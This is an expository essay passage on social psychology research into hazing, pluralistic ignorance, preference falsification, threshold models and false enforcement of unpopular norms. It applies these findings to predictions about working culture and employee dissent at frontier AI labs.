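American fraternities haze despite many rules against it. Cimino and Thomas report that, to their knowledge, every national fraternity and sorority organization and every college forbids hazing. At least 44 states have laws against it, and since December 2024 a federal law has required colleges to report incidents. A chapter that gets caught may have to close, and its members risk expulsion and criminal charges.

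These penalties give members a strong reason to hide what they do. Cimino and Thomas used paper surveys, paid respondents in cash, collected no demographic details and avoided the word "hazing", because members know they are supposed to deny it. Secrecy also makes it difficult to reform the ritual from inside. A member who thinks it has become dangerous can't ask an outsider for help without exposing his friends to punishment.

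Timing also helps hazing persist. A pledge would gain from abolition but has no say until a year later, when he has already been hazed. Abolition then wouldn't give him back his ten weeks. It would only make membership easier for the next group to get and reduce what his own membership proves, so he may vote to keep hazing even if he doesn't enjoy it. Keating and colleagues note that group members commonly believe newcomers should go through something like what they went through. Some initiates also see the hardship as fair. *Evaluating Hazing and Related Behaviors Intervention Prevention Efforts* (2025) describes one who regarded the activities as his own choice and a way to prove he belonged, and who thought the benefits of membership made up for them.

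Veterans can act on these preferences because they control entry. A dean can ban an ordeal but can't make members treat someone as a brother. Campo and colleagues found that leaders and older students were more likely to haze, so the people with the most influence over the rules were also the most involved. Former members may also be involved, a problem that Parks, Jones and Rogers (2022) examine in *Old Heads*.

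Cimino and colleagues argue that a ban can suppress hazing without removing the motive for it. Even the sorority members they studied wanted a harsher initiation when newcomers stood to gain more, and the researchers predict that many groups that don't haze will drift toward it. But their own table gives some reason for optimism. When the benefits were high, the sorority wanted a harshness of 3.94 and the fraternity 5.73, and the sorority does not in fact haze. Either its culture restrains its members or it attracts gentler people. Mahapatra reports that Cimino advises administrators to stop concentrating on prohibition and show fraternities how to run a challenging induction safely.

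### Hazing at work

There is much less evidence from workplaces. In *Justifying new employees' trials by fire* (Thomas and Meglich, 2019), a quarter of the people surveyed said colleagues had hazed them at work. Thomas and Meglich attribute hazing's persistence to system justification, the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair because they exist. This tendency could explain why even onlookers, who gain nothing from hazing, put up with it.

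The hazing people report at work is often more mundane than fraternity hazing. *Development and validation of the workplace hazing scale* presents a 15-item questionnaire covering segregation, verbal abuse, physical abuse, testing, and task-related hazing, and reports that workplace hazing harms newcomers. Task-related hazing is the hardest kind to identify, because someone has to do the boring jobs and it is often reasonable to give them to the least experienced person.

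*Workgroup hazing*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, describes a process close to the one Cimino proposes. Veterans control a newcomer closely at first, perhaps with a nickname like "newbie", and gradually replace control with trust as the newcomer meets their expectations. They may shut out newcomers who don't meet them. Objecting to the treatment could therefore make a new employee look untrustworthy.

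### The prediction for a lab

None of these studies took place at an AI lab, but a lab could have a harsh initiation too. Suppose a team makes every new researcher spend two months of nights watching training runs, although an automatic alarm would work just as well. Even people who did the same job for years at another company have to do it. The team says the nights bring everyone together.

If veterans' interests keep the practice going, those who have finished their night shifts will defend it even where it does nothing for the team. They should barely change their minds if a survey shows that newcomers who work nights feel no closer to their teammates than newcomers on teams without night shifts.

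Effort justification also predicts loyal veterans, but the two explanations differ on senior people who joined from outside and skipped the nights. These people have no suffering to justify, but on Cimino's account they should still want newcomers to do the nights, because they have status and shared work to protect. In the 2011 experiment, students wanted slightly more stressful initiations when they imagined themselves as heavy contributors than when they imagined contributing little (1.96 against 1.64).

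Support for harsh initiations should also depend on what newcomers get on their first day. They immediately get the prestige of a famous employer and access to its secrets, but their shares vest over several years. If Cimino is right, we should expect veterans to demand more from newcomers on a prestigious team than on an obscure one with the same pay and workload. The night shifts should be easiest to end where someone outside the team decides when a newcomer becomes a full member.

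## Pluralistic ignorance: misjudging what colleagues think

Effort justification and hazing both leave a practice with sincere defenders. A practice can also survive when hardly anyone supports it, as long as people mistakenly believe their colleagues do.

Suppose ten colleagues each rate weekend work at 3 out of 10, where 10 means strongly in favor, and each guesses that the other nine would rate it at 7. Each overestimates the others' support by 4 points. All ten come in on Saturday. Each would be glad if somebody else proposed stopping, but expects that proposing it would annoy the other nine.

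This group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Miller explains that people in this state are confident about what their colleagues think, but mistaken. They must also share the mistake, so one person misreading nine others doesn't count.

Miller describes an early example from a survey by Daniel Katz, a student of Allport's. Most white fraternity members told Katz they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they wrongly believed that most other members did, and most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out.

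### False consensus, the spiral of silence and preference falsification

Researchers usually measure pluralistic ignorance by comparing people's average view with their average guess about everyone else's. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, points out that much research on norms shows only that people respond to what they think others want, without checking whether those beliefs are correct.

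False consensus is the tendency to assume that other people are more like oneself than they are. A group can have both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance, although they sound like opposites. Suppose five of the ten colleagues rate weekend work at 2 and guess that the others rate it at 6, while the other five rate it at 4 and guess 8. The averages are still 3 and 7, so the group is as wrong about itself as before. But the people who give weekend work a higher rating also guess that others rate it higher. Miller distinguishes false consensus, a correlation between people's own views and their guesses, from pluralistic ignorance, a difference between the average view and the average guess.

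Political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence describes how a group might get into this state. Two of the ten love weekend work and talk about it constantly. The other eight think most of the group shares this view, so they keep quiet, and some start to voice agreement. A newcomer hears no one object, so she keeps quiet too. Meeting more colleagues doesn't correct her impression, because those who disagree hide it.

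Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly expressing a view one does not hold to avoid expected harm to one's social standing or career. It doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about what others think. All ten colleagues might praise weekend work in front of a manager they fear, each knowing that the other nine are pretending. Pluralistic ignorance can also occur without pretense, if the two enthusiasts are the only ones who ever bring up weekend work.

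### Why people misread each other

In a large organization, nobody can observe everyone, so people generalize from the colleagues they notice, who may be unusual. Miller cites studies of prisons in which guards and inmates each overestimated their peers' hostility to the other side. The most hard-line guards and inmates tended to appoint themselves spokesmen. In *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, Wardwell (1999) retells a 1932 study of a small town where one person had a similar effect. "Mrs. Salt", a respected leader of the Baptist church, gave her strict opinions freely. People rarely contradicted her in public, so church members believed that the rest of the congregation was closer to her views than they were themselves.

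That explanation doesn't work for a team of ten who see everything their colleagues do and still misjudge what those colleagues think. Each of them knows that their own cheerfulness on Saturday is an act, so it is odd that they take the cheerfulness of the other nine as genuine.

Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland studied a familiar form of pluralistic ignorance, in which a lecturer asks for questions, nobody raises a hand, and every confused student concludes that the others understood. Wardwell describes their experiments. In one, people read an almost incomprehensible paper alone, after being told they could fetch the experimenter if they had serious trouble. They guessed that 37% of participants would ask for help, but none did. In a second, people read the paper in groups of three to eight, and only some groups knew they could ask for help. Nobody asked, but people who could have asked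 rated their own understanding lower, relative to the others in the room, than people who couldn't. The people who could ask had apparently attributed the others' silence to understanding and their own to embarrassment.

Miller and McFarland's explanation is that people feel their own fear of embarrassment but can't see anyone else's. They come to believe they are more easily embarrassed than most people, and when others act exactly as they do, they attribute it to something other than fear of embarrassment. In a third experiment, students did rate themselves as more socially inhibited than the average student.

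People also overestimate how visible their feelings are, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. An engineer who sighs and says "another big weekend, then" may think she has protested when her colleagues heard small talk. Miller notes that managers overestimate how clearly they convey negative feedback, though not positive feedback. If the engineer believes her reluctance shows and sees none in her colleagues' faces, she will conclude that they don't feel any.

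### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known evidence comes from four studies of drinking at Princeton University, which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. Alcohol was central to social life there. Most older students belonged to eating clubs, which served it free from Thursday to Saturday.

In the first study, Wardwell explains, students rated how comfortable they were with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and how comfortable the average undergraduate was. They rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average undergraduate, which can't be true of students in general. They also underestimated how much other students' views varied. Because everyone had answered the questions in the same order, and "the average undergraduate" is rather abstract, Prentice and Miller varied the order in a second study and asked about friends instead, but they still found the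 gap.

The third study followed second-year students for about eight weeks between September and December. The men's own attitudes moved toward what they had wrongly believed the norm to be, while the women's did not. If people often respond as these men did, a group can come to hold a norm that its members at first only imagined.

The fourth study used a new and unpopular ban on beer kegs. Students tended to think that others opposed the ban more than they did themselves. Those who felt out of step were less willing to collect signatures against it, expected to attend fewer reunions, and were less inclined to donate money later. These are correlations, and students who already felt detached from Princeton might have given the same answers.

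In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) asked 143 new Princeton students to answer the same two questions on a scale from 1 to 11, and again four to six months later.

| Average comfort with drinking | Own, September | Average student, September | Own, later | Average student, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.76 | 7.63 | 7.08 | 7.54 |
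| Men | 7.15 | 7.87 | 7.05 | 7.12 |

The men closed the gap again, but this time by revising their guesses about what other students thought. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that first-year students could revise their guesses more easily because they had less experience of the campus, or that years of alcohol education had given students evidence that opinion was shifting. The claim that men adopt a false norm is based on one group of second-years, and the next group of men did not show the same result.

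The gap in September was also less than one point, and both averages were above 6, the midpoint of the scale. The typical student was therefore mildly comfortable with campus drinking and thought that others were a bit more so. Students misjudged how strongly others supported the norm, but they weren't keeping up a practice that most of them rejected. An older survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice describe, fits the definition better. Given five statements about drinking, fewer than 20% of students chose one of the two most permissive as their own view, while over 60% chose one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

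### Evidence from workplaces

In *What I Think You Think about Family and Work*, Munsch and Trimble O'Connor (2018) asked American workers what they thought of parts of the "ideal worker" norm, the belief that employees should be devoted to work above all else, and what they believed their coworkers thought. Regardless of sex or whether they had children, workers disliked working extremely long hours and putting work ahead of personal or family life. Munsch and Trimble O'Connor report that workers misjudged their coworkers' views on putting work first. They do not report the same error about long hours, so workers may already know that their colleagues dislike them.

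The evidence of misjudgment is clearer for flexible work. *Pluralistic Ignorance and the Flexibility Bias* (Munsch, Ridgeway and Williams, 2014) reports two experiments on attitudes to employees who ask to change their hours (flextime) or their place of work (flexplace). Participants believed that other people viewed flexible workers less favourably than they themselves did. In the second experiment, hearing that most high-status employees worked flexibly reduced the bias against flextime workers but not flexplace workers. The participants were online volunteers reading about imaginary employees, so the results describe general attitudes, not what colleagues in one office believe about each other.

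The most detailed workplace study concerns paternity leave in Japan, where fathers have a legal right to take it. In one poll, over 60% of men in their twenties to forties hoped to do so, but the share of fathers who did had never passed 3% when Miyajima and Yamaguchi (2017) wrote *I Want to but I Won't*. They surveyed 299 married men under 50 whose employers offered the leave, then another 425 a year later. On a scale from 1 to 6, the men in the first survey rated their own attitude toward leave at 4.22 on average and guessed 3.16 for men their age. In the second survey, the figures were 4.31 and 3.33.

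Miyajima and Yamaguchi noticed a problem with subtracting one rating from the other. A man who strongly favors leave and thinks others slightly favor it gets the same score as a man who is slightly against it and thinks others are strongly against it, though neither believes he disagrees with the majority about whether leave is good. The researchers therefore sorted the men by whether each rating was above or below the midpoint of 3.5. They also asked how much each man would want to take leave for a future child and how likely he would be to take it, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

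| Own view of leave, and guess about other men | First survey: want, would take | Second survey: want, would take |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable, others favorable | 4.97, 4.11 | 5.13, 4.60 |
| Favorable, others unfavorable | 4.67, 3.13 | 4.79, 3.63 |
| Unfavorable, others unfavorable | 2.79, 2.24 | 2.77, 2.03 |

The men in the middle row wanted leave about as much as those in the top row but were a full point less likely to take it. This difference is what we would expect if a mistaken belief were holding men back. The men in the middle row were also the largest group in the first survey, 118 of 299.

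This evidence isn't conclusive. A hostile boss might lead a man to think other men disapprove of paternity leave and also give him good reason not to ask for it. Miyajima and Yamaguchi also asked about men aged 20 to 49 in general, so a man who misjudged that group may still have judged his colleagues correctly. To estimate what men really think, they averaged the answers of men who chose to take a survey on paternity leave, and those men may like the idea more than most.

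People can also overestimate support for the gentler norm. In *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships*, Abraham, Collischon and colleagues (2022) used a survey of several thousand people in the German labor market in early 2021. Respondents were asked whether employers should avoid short-time work (reduced hours with part of the lost pay made up by unemployment insurance), top up the pay of staff on it, and allow work from home, and whether employees should tell their employer where they had been on holiday. Between 60% and 80% agreed at least somewhat with each measure, and supervisors' views differed little from everyone else's. On short-time work and holidays, many respondents overestimated how much others favored the employees' side. The researchers had predicted smaller errors on topics that people discuss more, and they don't highlight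 any misjudgment about working from home, which Germans had discussed far more.

People can also overestimate discontent. *The Job Satisfaction Paradox* reports that in a 2023 survey of American workers, most participants were satisfied with their own jobs, but over half believed that most Americans were not at all satisfied with theirs. That belief was more common among remote workers and people with fewer friends at work. An employee who is sure that all her colleagues secretly hate the long hours could be making the same mistake.

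### What happens when people learn the truth

If a false belief supports a practice, correcting the belief should weaken the practice. Schroeder and Prentice tested this in the second week of the Princeton school year. They had 452 new students watch a seven-minute video of drinking scenes and then talk for twenty minutes in their residential groups. In half the discussions, an older student described the research on pluralistic ignorance and asked why students might misread each other. In the others, students discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

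Four to six months later, 143 students answered a follow-up survey about how much they drank. Those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance averaged 3.1 drinks a week, and the rest averaged 5.05. About a fifth of each group didn't drink at all, so the difference came from students drinking less rather than quitting.

A drop of nearly 40% after a twenty-minute talk is remarkable, but there are reasons for caution. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The researchers reached only a third of the original students, because they had to stop when the student newspaper ran an article about the project. They also had no group without a discussion, because university officials thought it wrong to offer some students nothing. Without that comparison, the talk about responsible decisions might have increased drinking, as Schroeder and Prentice acknowledge, and the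 study could not rule this out.

By the follow-up, students in the two kinds of discussion gave similar estimates of how comfortable the average student was with drinking, so the talk about pluralistic ignorance can't have worked by giving students a lasting, more accurate idea of the average. Schroeder and Prentice think it weakened the norm's influence instead. Among students who had discussed responsible decisions, those who worried a lot about what others thought of them drank more than average, whatever they believed about their peers. Students with the same worry who had learned about pluralistic ignorance drank about as much as everyone else in their group. Perhaps knowing that some other people have doubts is enough, even if one's guess about the average stays the same. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't ask students how united they thought their peers were.

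Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues published a stronger test in 2020. They surveyed young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. The great majority privately supported women working outside the home and underestimated how many of the other men did. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, then let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% signed their wives up, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, about 16% of the first group's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the second group's. Signing up meant giving up the gift card, and the wives' applications are harder to attribute to a wish to please the researchers.

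Large campaigns have worked less well. Many American colleges tried to reduce drinking by publicizing how moderately most students drank, and *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002) reported substantial benefits in several early trials. But when David Foxcroft and colleagues pooled about seventy trials for a Cochrane review in 2015, they judged the effects too small to matter in practice. Many of these programs told students how much their peers drank, not what they thought of drinking, and a student reading a leaflet or a web page doesn't hear anyone else admit to doubts. The reviews are still a better guide to what an ordinary campaign will achieve than one small study at Princeton.

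Miller says a correction might fail because people have to believe the figures over what they see every day, and because even when they revise their guesses, they rarely go all the way. He thinks a correction works better if it also explains how people came to be misled, as the Princeton discussions did.

People who accept the figures may also have other reasons not to act. In the 1950s, a white mother in the United States who was willing to let her children play with Black children would still have had to face the neighbors who objected, even if she had learned that most agreed with her. Miller also describes an experiment that corrected students' beliefs about how often their peers took sexual risks. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither group talked to their partners about safe sex any more than before. The students had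 set themselves all three goals, but talking about safe sex is awkward, which makes it harder to change than something a person can just do.

### Are people flattering themselves?

All of this research depends on people describing their own views honestly. If the ten colleagues really rate weekend work at 7 but tell a researcher 3 because they want to seem balanced and humane, their guesses about each other are correct and there is no pluralistic ignorance. The Society Pages, a sociology site, raises this possibility about a comparison of how much students said they drank with how much they thought others drank. The students may have underreported their own drinking and been right about everyone else's.

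Miyajima and Yamaguchi designed their second survey to deal with this. They added a standard questionnaire that measures how far people describe themselves in an unrealistically good light, and took the scores into account. The gap between the men's own views and their guesses remained, as did the difference in willingness to take leave. The scores were only weakly related to attitudes to leave. But the researchers had to drop four of the questionnaire's thirteen questions because the answers were inconsistent, and a man who doesn't generally flatter himself might still do so on this subject.

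The German results are harder to explain as respondents trying to look good, because they said they were less supportive of employees than they thought other people were. The men in Riyadh gave up a gift card, which suggests that at least some of them meant what they said.

Self-flattery probably accounts for part of the gap in many studies. A gap of under a point, like the one among new Princeton students, could be mostly self-flattery, but a gap of 4 points out of 10 would be much harder to explain that way. Researchers can also ask in ways that hide individual answers. In a list experiment, for example, each person says only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of the lists include the sensitive statement. The difference between the average counts for the two kinds of list shows what share of people agree with it.

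### The prediction for a lab

If pluralistic ignorance keeps crunch or deference going at a frontier AI lab, an anonymous survey should find that employees like these practices much less than they think their colleagues do. The survey should ask employees to guess the views of their own team, because a researcher may misjudge the company as a whole but still know what the teammates whose opinions affect her think. A small prize for the most accurate guess would encourage people to guess carefully.

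People are likely to misjudge their colleagues' views more on some topics than on others. They complain about hours at lunch, so they may have a fair idea of how their colleagues feel about the hours, as Munsch and Trimble O'Connor's results hint. They should be further off on subjects that rarely come up, such as whether it is acceptable to put family before a launch or whether the safety tests ended too soon. People who work remotely or know few colleagues well should also misjudge more. A public statement like the one lab employees made in 2026 can't replace a survey, because it doesn't measure what the people who didn't sign believe about each other.

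Publishing the results should then change what people do. A lab could test this by showing the figures to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then comparing all the teams for several months on weekend logins and on objections raised at launch reviews. Logins should change more than objections, because anyone can quietly stop answering messages on a Saturday, but a researcher who learns that seven of her nine colleagues share her doubts about a model still has to raise them with a director who may not. If colleagues who privately agree with her would still criticize her for speaking up, she faces a real penalty, even though it results from their misjudging what others think. Discussing the results in groups would probably change behavior more than emailing a chart.

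The explanation would fail if employees guessed their colleagues' views correctly, or if they learned that they had been wrong and carried on as before. But if lab employees respond like the second-year men at Princeton in 1993, a survey taken several years late could find no gap, because by then they would have adopted the view they once wrongly attributed to everyone else. Asking new employees in their first month, and again a year later, for their own view and their guess at their colleagues' views would show whether they had changed their minds about the practice or about their colleagues.

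## How unpopular norms are enforced and how they collapse

An unpopular practice can survive even when people guess their colleagues' views correctly. The ten colleagues who work on Saturdays may all suspect that the others would rather be at home, but still come in because each expects trouble for whoever says so first. Miller argues that a norm won't change until the group recognizes that its members' attitudes have changed. That recognition may not be enough. *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) models people who want to act on their own preferences but also want to match the majority. Such people can keep an old norm going after most of them have stopped liking it.

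*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) describes two situations that look the same from outside. In the first, hardly anybody would punish a person who broke the norm, but nobody knows this. Such a norm is fragile. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, people stop admiring the naked emperor when a child laughs. In the second situation, people would punish the child, including many who can see that the emperor is naked.

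### The cost of speaking and the cost of pretending

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) bases a theory of revolutions on preference falsification. In this theory, people consider both reputation and integrity when they decide what to say in public. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters with company, approval and a sense of importance, and a larger side can offer more. Integrity matters because people dislike pretending, and they dislike it more the further they have to depart from what they think.

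Let *x* be how strongly an employee privately opposes her lab's pace, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and let *S* be the share of colleagues she expects to criticize it openly. She will criticize it too if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* is the reputational reward from the critics, *f* is the reward from those who publicly support the pace, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. Suppose each side's approval is worth 60 points times its share of the company, and complete honesty is worth 30 points. An employee who completely opposes the pace will speak once the share of colleagues she expects to do so passes her threshold of 25%. For a colleague whose opposition is 0.7, the threshold is 40%. Somebody who privately likes the pace has a threshold of 75%, so if the norm collapses and he expects more than that share to speak, he will join in criticism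 he doesn't believe.

This calculation doesn't include whether speaking up would change the lab's pace. Kuran leaves that out because one citizen among millions has almost no influence. That assumption is less convincing at a lab, where a senior safety researcher might delay a launch, and where someone who thinks a model could kill people may speak up whatever the consequences for her.

When people hide their opposition, nobody can see how close a regime is to falling. Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress it. After the Shah fell, people readily explained why the revolution had been inevitable.

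Kuran argues that a small event can make the opposition look slightly larger, which is enough for a few people with low thresholds to speak. The opposition then looks larger still, so more people speak. This is a preference cascade, in which people rapidly reveal hidden views as each person who speaks makes it safer for others. Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, asked Kuran why nobody can predict one. Kuran answered that the first person to speak doesn't know whether there will be a second, and the second doesn't know whether there will be a third. In Tunisia, a street vendor's self-immolation set off the uprising that began the Arab Spring, but tens of earlier self-immolations had not set off an uprising.

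### One hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much a group's behavior depends on the way thresholds are spread across its members. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he joins in. In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, so he will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

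If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, if a share *r* of people has joined so far, the share that will have joined at the next step is *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. (This *F* is unrelated to Kuran's.) The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. In one of Granovetter's calculations, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are, is a little below 12.2, and nearly everyone riots if it is a little above.

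Chance can matter as much as opinion. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose population has the original even spread of thresholds. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will have one person willing to start but nobody willing to be second. So roughly half the crowds will stay quiet or nearly quiet, although they all come from the same population.

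Friendship changes the result too. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined, so he holds back. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the weighted share is 52.5% and he joins.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, point out that a group that badly wants to act can stay stuck while a less eager one mobilizes completely. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, they would be far more willing to riot than Granovetter's crowd, but nobody would start. Macy and Evtushenko also found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. For example, the person with a threshold of 2 might be in a bad mood that day and join when there is only one rioter. Small differences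 may therefore matter less in real groups than in Granovetter's model, but inferring what people privately want from whether they acted is still risky.

### Why people punish views they share

These models explain why people keep quiet, but not why someone who dislikes a norm would punish another person for breaking it, a behavior called false enforcement. Centola, Willer and Macy suggest that people who only pretend to support a norm worry about being found out. Sincere supporters tend to despise people who follow the norm only for approval, and attacking a dissenter is an easy way to look sincere. In a witch hunt, for example, the accused prove their repentance by naming others.

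To test whether this motive could spread an unpopular norm through a population, they simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. A few are true believers, who always follow the norm and pressure others to follow it if enough of their neighbors don't. The rest are disbelievers, whose convictions range in strength from 0 to 0.38.

At the start, everyone acts on their own beliefs and nobody pushes anyone else to follow or reject the norm. A disbeliever starts to follow the norm when the share of her neighbors pushing for it, minus the share pushing against it, exceeds the strength of her conviction. She also starts to push others to follow it if that difference exceeds her conviction by more than 0.125, which is equivalent to one neighbor out of eight.

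Suppose three true believers live next to each other. A disbeliever next to all three feels a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. She will give in and start pressuring others if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of disbelievers. Her neighbors may then have three people pressuring them, and the pressure spreads outward. Once everyone nearby has given in, the true believers see no need to keep pressuring them. The disbelievers would keep enforcing the norm on one another even if the true believers left.

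In the simulations, five true believers clustered together could get nearly all of the other 995 people to follow and enforce the norm. Five believers scattered at random failed because no disbeliever had enough of them nearby. When everyone could see everyone else, true believers had little effect until they made up about a third of the population. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not stop the clustered believers.

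When the researchers replaced more than about 1% of local links with random links between distant people, the norm spread less far, and above 10% it didn't spread at all. Replacing links this way leaves neighbors with fewer enforcers in common, and people with distant contacts also see more accurately how few others support the norm.

In one version of the model, people who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, much as the second-year men at Princeton seemed to adopt a norm they had only imagined. The norm then collapsed because the converts, who no longer had anything to hide, stopped punishing others, and the people who had never converted stopped complying. Two thirds of the population ended up refusing to follow the norm, even though it had more sincere supporters than before. This result depends on the assumption that converts hold their new belief mildly. Veterans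 who have talked themselves into loving long hours might be much more zealous.

A simulation can show only that false enforcement could spread this way. Centola and his coauthors also cite a study of vegetarian housing cooperatives that conflicts with the simulation on one point. Members who mixed mainly with a close circle judged the norm more accurately, because friends admitted to each other that they sometimes ate meat. Honesty may therefore spread in small, close teams as well as pressure to conform.

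### Wine, nonsense and the lone dissenter

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested the behavior that the model assumes. In their first experiment, 52 students rated three nonalcoholic wines. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to wine C. Before rating the wines, each student saw ratings supposedly from four other tasters, whom the computer was simulating. All four praised A and rated B even lower than C. After the student's turn, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the first four and gave A and B the same rating.

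Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 rated B below A. The students then graded one another's tasting ability from A to F. The researchers randomly assigned half to grade in public and half to grade anonymously. Students who had gone along with the group favored the other conformists over the lone dissenter when their grades were public, but favored the dissenter when their grades were anonymous. Students who had not gone along favored the dissenter either way.

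Some of the 27 conformists may have sincerely preferred A. The wines were identical, but eleven students rated B *above* A, against the group, so people evidently tasted differences between them. But a sincere student had no reason to grade the dissenter more kindly in private, so sincerity can't explain the gap between public and anonymous grades. The experiment's weakness is that it split only 27 conformists between two conditions, leaving very few in each.

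The second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4, between a C and a D. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73, roughly a B minus. Students who had praised the passage gave the lone critic about the same grade as everyone else when grading was anonymous, and a lower one when it was public.

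The third experiment tested whether punishing a critic makes a person's praise look sincere. In it, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same passage in a group discussion and then graded two other people, one who agreed with him and one who didn't. Half the students learned that he had given both the same score, and half that he had marked the critic down. They then guessed what he had privately thought of the passage before the discussion. The guesses averaged 6.31 out of 10 when he had graded both equally and 7.73 when he had marked the critic down. Students who read that he had punished the critic also suspected him less of pretending. So false enforcement seems to convince observers, at least those who aren't pretending themselves.

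In a pilot of the wine experiment, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, and the students disagreed. Willer and his coauthors conclude that false enforcement may require some doubt about who is right, unless the pressure is much stronger than anything they applied. The students also gave up nothing by grading somebody down, and the researchers expect that people would do it less if they had to give something up. But these students were strangers who would never need one another's approval again, so colleagues might punish more.

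### How many committed dissenters it takes

If pretenders defend a norm, a lone dissenter may achieve nothing, but a group of dissenters might succeed. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to change a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both people typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

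The researchers then added people working for them who always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, it failed, and on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants switched. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

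Centola and colleagues state in their paper that they do not expect 25% to be a universal threshold for changing a norm, so it may take more or fewer than 500 determined people to change the culture of a lab with 2,000 employees. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past encounters people remember when choosing what to do. Earlier theoretical work had suggested 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%. In Research Live's *Tip the balance*, however, Centola says that people could eliminate sexism from office culture "if only a few more people join the cause."

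A company also differs from the naming game in ways that could raise or lower the figure. Employees who already dislike crunch might need less persuading than the players, who had no reason to care which name won. But the players could not be frightened, bribed or fired, whereas a company can promote the loyal and dismiss the stubborn, which shrinks the minority while it is trying to grow. Players also met one another at random and as equals, while an engineer may deal with her manager far more than with anyone else, and the manager's opinion affects her pay. Changing what people say about safety testing also wouldn't change the launch schedule if the board sets it. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist in a simple setting, but it doesn't provide a figure for a lab.

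### Common knowledge and the public list

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone in the crowd in Andersen's story could see that the emperor was naked before the child said so. When the child spoke, they learned that everyone else had now heard it too.

Private conversations can spread a fact to everyone without making it common knowledge. Suppose four researchers, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan, all think a model needs more testing. Each will object at the launch meeting only if sure that at least two of the others will. Ana and Chloe have each talked privately with Ben and with Dan. So each of the four knows that two colleagues agree, which is as many as they need.

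All four still keep quiet. Ana has never discussed the testing with Chloe, and for all Ana knows, Chloe thinks it was fine. If so, Ben is sure of only one ally, Ana, and will say nothing. The same is true of Dan, so Ana can't count on either of them. The other three can reason the same way. More conversations might help, but after each new one they would still have to wonder who else knows about it. A note on the wall with four signatures solves the problem in a minute, because everyone can read it and see that the others have read it.

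A public list of names has other advantages over talk. The signers have already taken some of the risk of speaking out, so readers have less reason to fear that they will back out. Readers can also look for people like themselves. A junior engineer with an uncertain visa learns more from another junior engineer's signature than from that of a founder who left rich. Anonymous signatures are less useful for this, but they still help show how many people agree.

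The organizers can also remove the need for anyone to go first. Suppose they collect names in confidence and promise to publish only if at least 50 people sign. In Granovetter's second crowd, where the riot stopped at one person, 50 people have a threshold of 49 or less. If they trust the organizers, all 50 can sign, since each knows their name will appear only with at least 49 others. Publication then brings in the person with a threshold of 50, and eventually everyone, even though nobody has a threshold of 1. The scheme depends on confidentiality, because an employer who gets hold of an unfinished list would know whom to watch.

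### The prediction for a lab

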